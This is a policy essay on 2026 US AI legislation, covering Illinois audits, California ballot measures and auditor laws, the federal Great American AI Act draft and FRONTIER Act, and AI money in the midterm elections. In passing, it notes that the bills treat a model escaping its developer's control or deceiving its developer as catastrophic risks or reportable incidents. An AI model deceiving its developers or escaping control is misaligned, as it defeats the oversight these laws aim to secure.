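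SB 315 was also much easier to defend than SB 3444. Legislators who voted for SB 3444 would have had to explain why a careless company should not pay for a disaster. SB 315 mostly imposed requirements that companies already faced in two other large states, and Republicans won changes before the final vote. OpenAI had backed SB 3444 first and failed, so the success of SB 315 doesn't show that companies could get whatever they wanted in Illinois.

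Congress's inaction also helped. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Moore that state laws were creating "a de facto nationwide approach" in the absence of federal rules. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued that opponents of regulation had helped bring about SB 315 by obstructing federal rules. This is plausible, but a wish for uniform rules cannot fully explain OpenAI's position, because the audits made Illinois's rules less like those of the other two states.

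Shakeel Hashim, who wrote Transformer's account of OpenAI's reversal, thought the company might be taking the dangers more seriously or might just be "reading the room". The evidence fits both explanations. Either way, OpenAI had apparently never endorsed third-party audits in a state bill before, and it will have to pay for them.

### The children's ballot measure in California

In 2025, Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, co-sponsored a California chatbot bill that OpenAI's lobbyists and other technology groups opposed, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that October. Common Sense then planned to take the issue to voters through a ballot initiative, and OpenAI planned an initiative of its own.

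CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's initiative largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense's would have banned children from using some AI systems. Under the terms of each, if voters approved both, only the one with more votes would take effect. OpenAI's milder initiative could therefore have blocked the stricter one even if most voters had supported both.

On 9 January 2026 the two organizations agreed to back a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to estimate or verify users' ages, give parents control over how their children use AI, and ban advertising aimed at children. It would also stop chatbots from encouraging emotional dependence in children or simulating romantic relationships with them, according to Common Sense Media (2026), which wrote the measure. SecurityBrief US's *OpenAI backs California ballot bid on youth AI safety* (2026)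 adds that it would provide for audits and risk assessments, which the state's attorney general would enforce.

Common Sense gave up two of its original proposals, a ban on cellphones in schools and a provision letting parents and children sue major AI companies, according to a news story republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI planned to spend at least $10 million to get the measure onto the ballot, according to two people cited in the story who knew about the deal.

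Giving up the right to sue was a large concession because it left enforcement to the attorney general, who has limited staff and may decide not to pursue a case even when a family has a strong claim. OpenAI supported new duties toward children while avoiding a new way for families to enforce them. Common Sense avoided a campaign against a much richer opponent and won OpenAI's support for restrictions that went well beyond the company's own initiative.

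Other online safety groups criticized the compromise, saying it did not protect children enough, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. The measure would have amended the state constitution, which legislators cannot change without another statewide vote, so protections that proved too weak could have been difficult to strengthen.

OpenAI also supported child safety rules in the legislature. In August, OpenAI (2026) urged Newsom to approve SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots. The company wrote that the bill built on youth safety measures that OpenAI "has long supported", though it had lobbied against a children's chatbot bill a year earlier.

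### SB 813 and AB 1405

Illinois had required large developers to undergo audits but had largely left them to find a suitable auditor themselves. California addressed the problem of finding one with two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI developers' safety practices, can check whether AI systems comply with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

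These laws could help address TechNet's complaint about Illinois. A registry helps developers find auditors and gives the public some idea of who is checking the companies' claims. Auditors will still rely on fees from the companies they assess, so the quality of their audits will depend largely on how strictly California applies its standards and whether it removes auditors who are too lenient.

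SB 813 took more than a year and a half to become law. Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2025. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the bill's source as Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification. The Senate passed the bill 31 to 7, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). At that point, it would still have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The title of the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), mentions only independent verification organisations.

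In an early version, private bodies would also have certified AI systems, and certification could have helped protect a developer sued over a certified system, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That would have required more of developers than SB 3444, which let them qualify for protection without any outside assessment. But it would also have made a certificate far more valuable, giving developers a stronger reason to look for an undemanding certifier.

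*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, described the new law as the first framework of its kind in the country. Connecticut's legislature had already passed a bill that spring for a smaller, voluntary pilot program with independent verification organisations.

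## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, while Illinois's SB 315 was waiting for the governor's signature, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had defended the ten-year moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Unlike earlier attempts at preemption, the draft offered a bargain. States would stop regulating the development of AI models for three years, and in return, companies that train the most powerful models would face federal rules, some stricter than any state's.

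Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Trahan wrote that she had been persuaded by Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities that Anthropic announced in April. Her willingness to preempt state laws had already drawn "significant pushback", Roll Call (2026) reported. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors' argument that policy for such a technology would last only "if it's written by both parties". Two more Democrats and two more Republicans joined Obernolte and Trahan in releasing the draft.

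### The June executive order and the Fable shutdown

Mythos also changed the White House's position. A few days before the draft appeared, President Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. It set up a voluntary framework in which some frontier developers can share models with the government before releasing them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, says the National Security Agency would lead the testing, which would focus on models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

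On 12 June the administration went much further, using export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock was unsure whether the decision was wise, but he objected that officials had relied on powers not designed for AI models and had given Anthropic no due process. He thought the episode showed that Congress urgently needed to write proper rules.

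The White House was an unreliable ally for anyone drafting these bills. It had been sceptical of putting strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Within eight days of the House draft's release, it had imposed a stricter requirement on one company than any in the draft.

### What the draft required of developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* took much of its frontier section from the state laws. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and placed its main duties on "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. California, New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. Developers with between $50 million and $500 million in revenue had lighter duties. Those below $50 million had none, whereas the state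 laws place some duties on every frontier developer.

The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model had to cause the harm in one of three ways: by giving someone help that was not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Unlike the state laws, the draft did not require all the deaths or damage to come from a single incident.

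A large developer would have a year to publish and start following a safety framework. The framework would have to explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model or use it internally, protects its weights from theft, and responds to incidents. The company would have to review the framework every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. Smaller frontier developers would not need a framework, but they too would have to publish a report with each new model.

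The draft gave developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if the incident put lives in imminent danger. The 15-day deadline matched California's and was much longer than the 72 hours allowed in New York and Illinois. But the draft counted more events as incidents. Unlike the California and New York laws, it required a report on any unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. It also counted any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, that could include every time a user tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards, so CAISI might have received far more reports than it could study.

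The maximum fine was $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. The Future of Privacy Forum thought this might be weaker than the state penalties, because New York and Illinois allow $3 million for a repeat violation and do not clearly limit a continuing one to $1 million a day. A company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could still owe $30 million under the federal proposal. State attorneys general who chose to take part could receive the reports and sue, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would take priority.

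### Audits and the test of acceptable risk

The draft would require large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by CAISI, every six months. Like Illinois's auditors, these organisations would check whether a company followed the law and its own framework. They would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough.

The standard for that judgment was "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which meant that a model's expected benefits had to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. The simplest way to apply it is to compare the benefits with the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. A model that would bring $50 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion.

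Many people would find a 1% chance of such a disaster unacceptable, particularly since much of the benefit would go to the company and its customers while strangers bore much of the risk. The test also depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well. CAISI could have dealt with some of these problems through its rules for auditors. Even so, the draft set a test for whether a model was safe enough, a question the three state laws leave to the developer.

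It was less clear what would happen if the answer was no. Bullock pointed out that CAISI could penalize a company for not hiring an auditor or for refusing access to records, but the company might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. If a company's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor had to refer the violation to the attorney general within seven days. Trahan's office told critics it might strengthen this part.

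The draft would also protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits over disasters caused by the models they had assessed. This would make it easier to find willing firms, but would remove one reason for them to be careful. The main protection against lenient auditors would be CAISI, which would have to revoke an auditor's license if the models the auditor had verified turned out not to meet the standard.

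The draft would have made CAISI a regulator that licensed auditors, read their reports, demanded extra audits and referred violations to the attorney general. It moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and authorized $100 million a year for three years, which Congress would still have to appropriate. Bullock doubted that the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, would make the work a priority, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

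The frontier rules, CAISI's new powers and the preemption of state laws would all expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, but they would not all start at the same time. The preemption clause set no later start date, so if the draft had become law on 1 January 2027, states would apparently have had to stop enforcing their development laws that day. Developers would not have needed a federal safety framework or an auditor until 1 January 2028. California could therefore have lost SB 53's framework requirement a year before the federal one began, and developers would have needed auditors for only two of the three years.

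### Where development ends and deployment begins

The draft barred states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before making a model available: setting its training objectives, training and fine-tuning it, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still regulate how companies offered and used AI products. They could also apply general laws, such as those on fraud or discrimination, and people could still sue under the common law.

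The clause applied to "any" AI model, although the federal rules covered only the largest models. A state could therefore lose its rule on how a small company trains a program that screens job applicants, with no federal rule to replace it.

California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, shows how hard the line is to draw. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly preempt the law because it tells developers what to disclose about training. California could argue that the duty arises when a company offers its system to the public, and that the company can comply without changing how it trains its models. That argument is reasonable, but it applies about as well to the transparency rules in SB 53, which nearly everyone expected the draft to preempt. The reports required by the draft did not have to describe training data,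 so the public would lose this information if AB 2013 were preempted.

SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois are the simplest case, because the draft would have replaced them with federal rules on the same subjects. These laws regulate how companies assess and control dangerous models before release. Some details would have been lost, including New York's requirement that large developers register and disclose their owners, and probably California's and Illinois's internal channels for employees to raise concerns anonymously. In exchange, the draft would have introduced licensed auditors with the power to judge a company's safeguards.

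Whether the draft would preempt a state rule on AI in hiring depends on what the rule requires. A rule that employers tell applicants that software will screen them regulates use and should survive. The draft would probably preempt a rule requiring the software's maker to test a model for racial bias before selling it. A rule forbidding employers to use software that has not passed a bias test would be the hardest to classify, because it formally regulates employers but in effect determines what developers must build.

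Courts would probably look at a state law's effect. Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the sales ban worked as a command to them. Applying this reasoning, Bullock expected the draft to preempt the law that had replaced Colorado's AI Act, as well as some of California's rules on automated decisions. He also expected it to preempt part of Texas's 2025 law, including the ban on developing AI systems with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material.

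Opponents of preemption were not alone in questioning where development should end and deployment begin. The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, raised the same question in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

### The objection from Americans for Responsible Innovation

ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* argued that the distinction fails because the company that deploys an AI product often cannot fix it. An employer that buys hiring software has no access to its training data or weights. If the software discriminates, only the developer can change the model, and the developer's records may be needed to prove what went wrong. A state that may regulate only the employer would have only blunt options, such as banning AI from hiring.

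The group made the same argument about chatbots that encourage self-harm and models that imitate an artist's voice. It concluded that the draft would turn today's floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. However, it said it would never oppose a thoughtful federal framework just because it was too modest.

The argument is strongest where a state wants developers to prevent harm before selling a product, and weaker where a state needs evidence of discrimination. An investigator can submit matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race and compare how the software ranks them, without access to any training data. Developers would still have to hand over records in lawsuits under general discrimination law. Companies that deploy a model can often filter out some harmful outputs, though they cannot change what the model learned.

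The sponsors gave a different account of the line in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, a 2026 press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, said it set a national standard for how companies develop models "while preserving the ability of states and parents to protect children". She argued that fifty sets of state rules would help China and do little for consumers. The sponsors stressed that they had released the draft to collect objections, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, called it only "an encouraging first step".

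Houchin's assurance went further than the draft's text, which had no exception for child-safety laws as such. The Future of Privacy Forum thought a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but one requiring changes to a model's training or design might not. Bullock was similarly unsure about Idaho's chatbot law and others like it, because retraining their models might be the only way for companies to comply.

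### Who opposed the draft

Bullock joked that the draft was a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee, because some companies and leading House Democrats opposed it. The table compares what the draft offered with the general policies of the two AI companies and the two political networks on preemption and regulation.

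| Group | Position | Reason, or how the draft compared with its aims |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' commission on AI | Critical of the draft | Said it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" |
| White House | Sceptical of strict requirements on companies | Had asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Opposed | Preemption would reach laws on hiring, children and artists, and the federal rules set no substantive safety requirements |
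| Most AI safety groups | Opposed, by Bullock's account | Preemption reached beyond the frontier laws that the draft would replace |
| Child-safety advocates | Opposed, by Bullock's account | Preemption might reach state laws on chatbots |
| Some technology companies | Opposed, according to ArentFox Schiff | The draft offered the industry uniform rules on development, but with audits and daily fines |
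| Leading the Future | General policy: one federal law in place of state laws | States would keep their rules on deployment, and preemption would expire after three years |
| Public First | General policy: no preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards | Federal audits would be stronger than any state's, but many other state rules would have no replacement |
| OpenAI | General policy: the federal government should set rules for frontier models | The draft would do this, with more demanding audits than those OpenAI had endorsed in Illinois |
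| Anthropic | General policy: binding transparency rules for developers of the most powerful models | The draft would require this nationwide, but would also preempt laws on unrelated subjects |

The commission's criticism was awkward for Public First, which had paid for advertisements supporting two of the commission's co-chairs, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer. If the network had wanted to accept a bargain like this one, it would have had to persuade politicians it had just helped keep in office.

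The network's own view is uncertain, but Brad Carson, who leads Public First, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, which rejected the draft outright. That suggests he thought the federal rules were too weak to justify what states would lose.

### Was the draft worth the price?

Bullock made the most careful case against the draft, partly because he admired much of it. He called it the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought that passing it as written would do more harm than good.

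He argued for the framework on the grounds that serious regulation may become necessary within a few years, and that only the federal government, not the states, has the expertise and authority for such national security work. He said the government should start now because that expertise takes years to build. Bullock credits Anton Leicht with the same point.

He also thought federal rulemaking would make existing requirements effective. Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in brief and general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum standard for these frameworks. In Illinois, companies choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock feared that auditors would compete for business by being lenient, but CAISI could refuse to license those who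 did.

He weighed these gains against the state laws that the draft would stop. He was less concerned about existing laws than about those that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable and legislators may accept rules they would reject today. He also thought it was politically foolish to ask child-safety groups to give up state laws for a bill with no child-safety rules. Because Congress has been much slower to act than the states, he worried that a good but inadequate framework might remain in place indefinitely.

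A few commentators argued that the draft would preempt only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and similar laws, which would mean that Bullock exaggerated the damage. Bullock agreed that this limit would be "a very reasonable compromise", and said that most AI safety groups would support the draft or stay neutral if the sponsors made the limit clear. But he doubted that courts would read "specifically regulating" so narrowly, and his slaughterhouse example makes that doubt reasonable.

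Houchin also replied that the three-year limit "ensures Congress remains engaged". If Congress did nothing, states would get their powers back. This only partly answers the fear of permanent preemption, since Congress might find it easier to extend an old law than to write a better one.

Leicht replied with his complaint that the alliance against preemption could not bargain. Bullock partly shared this worry and warned that if critics simply rejected the draft, the executive branch would keep improvising, as it had with Fable.

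Recent events support Bullock's view of the value of state authority. Three states enacted frontier laws in a little over nine months, and Illinois added audits that the first two lacked, while Congress enacted nothing comparable. But none of the three laws sets a minimum safety standard, and legislators in California and New York gave up stronger rules to get a governor's signature. Waiting for the states might not have produced the kind of assessment the draft proposed. The obvious solution was to keep the draft's federal rules and preempt less state law.

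### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* called the original draft the most serious bipartisan effort yet to advance comprehensive AI legislation. The table compares that draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

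| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Audits of compliance | Every six months | Every year |
| Assessments of whether safeguards are adequate | Every six months, for all large developers | At least every six months, but only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
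| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Federal supervisor | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict it |
| State laws preempted | Any that specifically regulate the development of an AI model | Developers' duties on risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting |
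| Duration | Three years | No expiry date |

The new spending test addresses a weakness in the state laws, which apply their main duties only to companies with high revenue. A company that spends billions on training but has sold little could now qualify as large, though one with almost no revenue would still be exempt from the framework and audit requirements, however much it spent.

Some changes made the rules stricter. The June draft allowed the under secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, and the bill requires it. Large developers must register, disclose their main owners and send the government regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The bill also added cases where a model deceives its developer to the list of incidents, but dropped the broad category of failed safeguards.

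Other changes helped the companies. Harm now counts as catastrophic only if it arises from a single incident. Only the very largest developers need the more thorough assessment, and that duty begins a year after Commerce licenses an assessor able to do the work, so it would never begin if Commerce licensed none. The bill also omits the June draft's whistleblower section, which Bullock had criticized for protecting only people who reported violations of law.

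### The power to stop a model

The emergency power partly addresses Bullock's complaint about enforcement. If an assessor finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. If the risk is not imminent, the company must explain what it intends to do but still does not have to follow the assessor's recommendations.

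A provisional order can last up to 45 days. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, though the secretary can skip this if the danger is too urgent. The company then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it by making a new finding. Until the secretary issues a final order, the company can bring only constitutional claims in court.

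Violating an order under the FRONTIER Act can bring a penalty of $10 million a day. People can be imprisoned for up to ten years, but only if they violate an order wilfully. SB 1047 had no prison terms, although its opponents warned of jail.

The word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is not close. A secretary who disliked a company might use that definition against it, and a judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

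The bill would also limit the government by making this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Repeating the Fable shutdown on that ground would require written reasons, a hearing and notice to Congress. Officials could try to avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as espionage.

### Narrower preemption

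Most importantly, the bill no longer relies on the word "development". It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, undergoing outside audits related to those risks, and reporting safety incidents to a government. The bill expressly preserves general laws, rules on how others use AI, state purchasing rules, and laws that protect minors from AI systems.

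This clarifies the status of most of the laws that were hard cases under the June draft. AB 2013 would probably survive, because its disclosures about training data do not concern catastrophic risk. A requirement that developers test hiring software for bias would probably survive too. Texas could keep its ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois remain the obvious targets.

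Even the fate of these state laws is uncertain, because the bill does not define "new". If it means obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, SB 53 might survive, since it took effect on 1 January 2026. If it means any obligation beyond the federal requirements, much of SB 53 would be preempted. The sponsors presumably wanted to replace the state laws, but a court would have to decide whether the bill's wording does that.

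The incident-reporting area is also broader than the other two. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not they are catastrophic. A state might therefore be unable to require developers to report cases in which a chatbot encouraged an adult's suicide.

However, the bill does not expressly stop a state from banning the release of unreasonably risky models, because such a ban falls outside the three areas of disclosure, audits and incident reporting. SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act both included this ban, and companies had fought it harder than any other rule. Companies would probably argue that a state ban obstructed Congress's purpose, and the outcome would be uncertain.

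The narrower preemption is close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had called reasonable, and it removes much of Americans for Responsible Innovation's objection. States would give up less authority than under the June draft, but opponents lost the expiry date, so the preemption would be permanent unless Congress changed the law.

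## The November 2026 congressional elections

Many of the legislators who will decide whether the FRONTIER Act passes stood for election on 3 November 2026. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. A recount in Minnesota on 3 December gave them their 260th House seat, according to The National Memo's *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026), which also reports that Republicans lost nine Senate seats.

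AI and data centers came up in campaigns across the country, but the two large AI networks mostly stayed out of the races that decided control of Congress. Using federal records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Alex Bores in New York. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

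### What the funds spent

The $72.3 million in Transformer's tracker covers only independent expenditures in federal races. According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the site collects FEC filings every six hours and replaces amended reports. Gage divides the total into $27.9 million from committees that favour light rules and $44.4 million from AI safety and populist committees. The populist committees supplied only part of the second sum but grew quickly. According to figures in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, Guardrails Alliance had less than $400,000 at the end of June and later spent more than $2 million on just two races.

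Citation Needed's tracker gives a slightly higher total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), published two days after the vote. Both trackers use FEC records, so the difference probably comes from which committees each counts as AI groups.

NDTV Profit reports much larger figures, with more than $63 million for Public First and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Together they total at least $117 million, about $45 million more than Transformer found for all AI committees combined.

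Public First supplied its own figure. By Transformer's count, all the AI safety and populist committees together reported $44.4 million in independent expenditures. Unless that count missed a great deal, at least $18 million of Public First's total must have paid for other things, such as staff, polling or issue advertisements. There is a similar but smaller gap in the race for Bores's seat, where Public First's total for him was about $15 million and HR NEWS gives roughly $13.2 million from federal records.

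Leading the Future's $54 million includes more than $2 million that a tracker of federal races would leave out, because it supported Byron Donalds's successful campaign for governor of Florida. The $54 million is probably nearly all of the network's spending. The network had raised $75.8 million by mid-2026 and finished the campaign with just over $20 million, so it spent about $55 million, or more if it raised money after mid-2026.

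Transformer's figure of $27.9 million for the industry's side looks too low. In mid-2026, Citation Needed had already counted $24.7 million in independent expenditures by Leading the Future, and the network spent another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October. Unless those counts overlap, the total was about $32 million before the last week of the campaign.

The best estimate of spending on advertising about federal candidates is $70 million to $80 million. The $117 million figure is closer to what the two networks spent in total, but more than half of it depends on a number that only Public First can check.

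All these totals predate the reports that committees had to file on 3 December. Those reports cover 15 October to 23 November, according to *FEC FORM 3X* (2026) from MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. They should add more information about late donors than about late advertisements, because committees had already reported the advertisements within a day or two.

| Fund | Spending | Results | Sources |
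|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 candidates won; two races uncalled at the time | NDTV Profit |
| Public First | More than $63 million by its own count | 10 of 17 candidates won | NDTV Profit |
| Guardrails Alliance | More than $1 million each against Jimmy Gomez and Aaron Flint | All five targets lost | Daily Caller News Foundation; Gage |
| Tomorrow Together | Not reported | All six targets lost | Gage |
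| Alliance for a Better Future | About $2 million on three Senate races | All three candidates lost | Gage |

### Why the success rates mislead

On these numbers, Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%. Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates who were going to win anyway, so the difference doesn't show that its money worked better.

Gage identifies three competitive general-election races in which the Leading the Future network backed a candidate, and all three candidates lost: Senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st district and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's 1st. She also credits the network with the victory of Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, in a seat that Miller and colleagues describe as hotly contested. If his race counts as competitive, the network won one of four competitive races. It won 40 of the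 42 other races with a declared winner, or 95%.

For two of the three candidates who lost, the network's support was also less clearly aimed at the general election than it appears. Transformer reported in March that the network's Republican arm had spent $509,067 on advertisements for Buckhout before her primary, which she won by five points. Fox News reported in April that the network would support Flint in his primary, in a district that then looked reliably Republican. Both candidates won the primaries the network had tried to influence, then lost the general election. Moskowitz also received his support, a little over $300,000, during the primaries. Judging by the timing, Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive general election, Graham's.

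Public First's Democratic candidates did better than its Republican ones. Its winning Democrats included Manny Rutinel in Colorado, Brian Poindexter in Ohio, Bob Brooks in Pennsylvania and Scott Wiener in California. Four of its Republicans lost, including Scott Singer, whom Moskowitz beat, but Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska kept his seat. Supporting both parties therefore lowered the network's success rate in 2026.

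Counting races also gives a $150,000 purchase the same weight as a $15 million one. White's *Election results* scored the combined primary spending of crypto and AI super PACs on seats on the November ballot. The committees got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, but 28% of their money had gone to the losing side. The Bores campaign alone accounted for about a quarter of what Public First says it spent.

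Winning candidates do not always take the positions of the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent $2 million on advertisements for Donalds, who then came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, who got nearly $600,000, sounded closer to the network's position when he stressed innovation and competitiveness.

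### South Carolina and Colorado

Leading the Future seems to have initially expected an easy Republican win in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. In September it announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in South Carolina, Louisiana, Mississippi and South Dakota. As Graham's seat began to look vulnerable, the network's Republican arm and Building the Future, a new super PAC linked to the network, spent more. Press reports put their final total at $4.8 million.

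Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and ran on a broad technology platform that included phone-free schools and stronger online protections for children. Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote.

Brad Carson of Public First said the result proved that "being pro-data center can't help you". One race can't prove that, especially in a year when Republicans also lost statewide races in Texas. The result also isn't good evidence that the advertisements failed. Most of the money arrived because Graham was already at risk of losing, and a fund that backs struggling candidates will lose more often than one that backs safe incumbents, even if its advertisements are equally good.

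In Colorado's 8th district, Rutinel made his record on AI regulation central to his campaign. He was an architect of the state's AI Act, which the legislature replaced before it took effect. Public First supported him, and he will enter the House alongside Wiener.

Rutinel's victory is weak evidence that AI won him votes, because the national swing toward Democrats helped him regardless of his views on the issue. The victory matters more because it undercuts Leading the Future's attempt to make an example of Bores, since two legislators known for writing AI laws have now won seats in Congress.

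### The populists' targets and the national swing

AI populists had the best record of any group. Gage counts 11 targets, six for Tomorrow Together and five for Guardrails Alliance, all of whom lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both lists, so the two organizations targeted ten different politicians, nine of them Republicans.

The defeat of all nine Republicans is less impressive in a year like 2026 than it sounds. If each already had an 80% chance of losing and the races were independent, all nine would have lost about 13% of the time without any help from the populists. The actual chance would have been higher because a national swing moves many races in the same direction.

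Other results point the same way. Republicans including Zach Nunn in Iowa and Mike Lawler in New York lost close races in which AI super PACs had spent nothing, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. Four Republicans backed by Public First also lost, although the network wants stricter AI rules. Susan Collins in Maine, Mike Rogers in Michigan and Ashley Hinson in Iowa lost with support from Alliance for a Better Future, which Gage counts among the industry's allies although it calls for tougher rules. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for their allies in the AI dispute, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better.

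Still, anger about AI may have produced some of the swing. Sherrod Brown, who beat Husted, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the Texas governorship, both campaigned on unease about data centers. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that her party's AI message had put voters off and that "'beat China' did not resonate at all" where it needed to. Comparing the targeted Republicans with similar Republicans whom no AI group attacked could show whether the committees' money made a difference. If the targets lost no more ground than the others, the populists probably picked opponents who would have lost anyway.

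Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic representative from Los Angeles, lost his seat after Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him, a large sum for one House district. Because he was a Democrat, his loss is harder to attribute to a national move toward Democrats.

The money may have decided the result. But Guardrails may also have picked Gomez because he already looked beatable, and some voters may have wanted to replace incumbents of either party. Polls from before the group's first advertisements would help distinguish between these explanations, as would a comparison with other California Democrats it did not target.

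Even so, Gomez's defeat may help the populists more than the nine Republican defeats. Democrats in safe seats had little reason to fear losing to a Republican, but his loss gives other Democrats a reason to worry about groups like Guardrails, whatever caused it.

### Exit polls and data center votes

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decisions. Two-thirds said AI will harm society more than it will help.

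The question behind the 56% figure combined AI and data centers, so the result doesn't show whether voters were worried about high electricity bills or a catastrophe. People are also more likely to call an issue a major factor when a pollster asks about it by name than when they have to rank it against inflation or health care. Shortly before the election, HR NEWS noted that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Both findings can be true, since an issue can matter to most people even if very few consider it their top concern.

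Politicians can infer from the two answers that few voters will reward a candidate for defending the industry, but not what kind of AI law voters want. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective predicted that members of Congress would now be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money.

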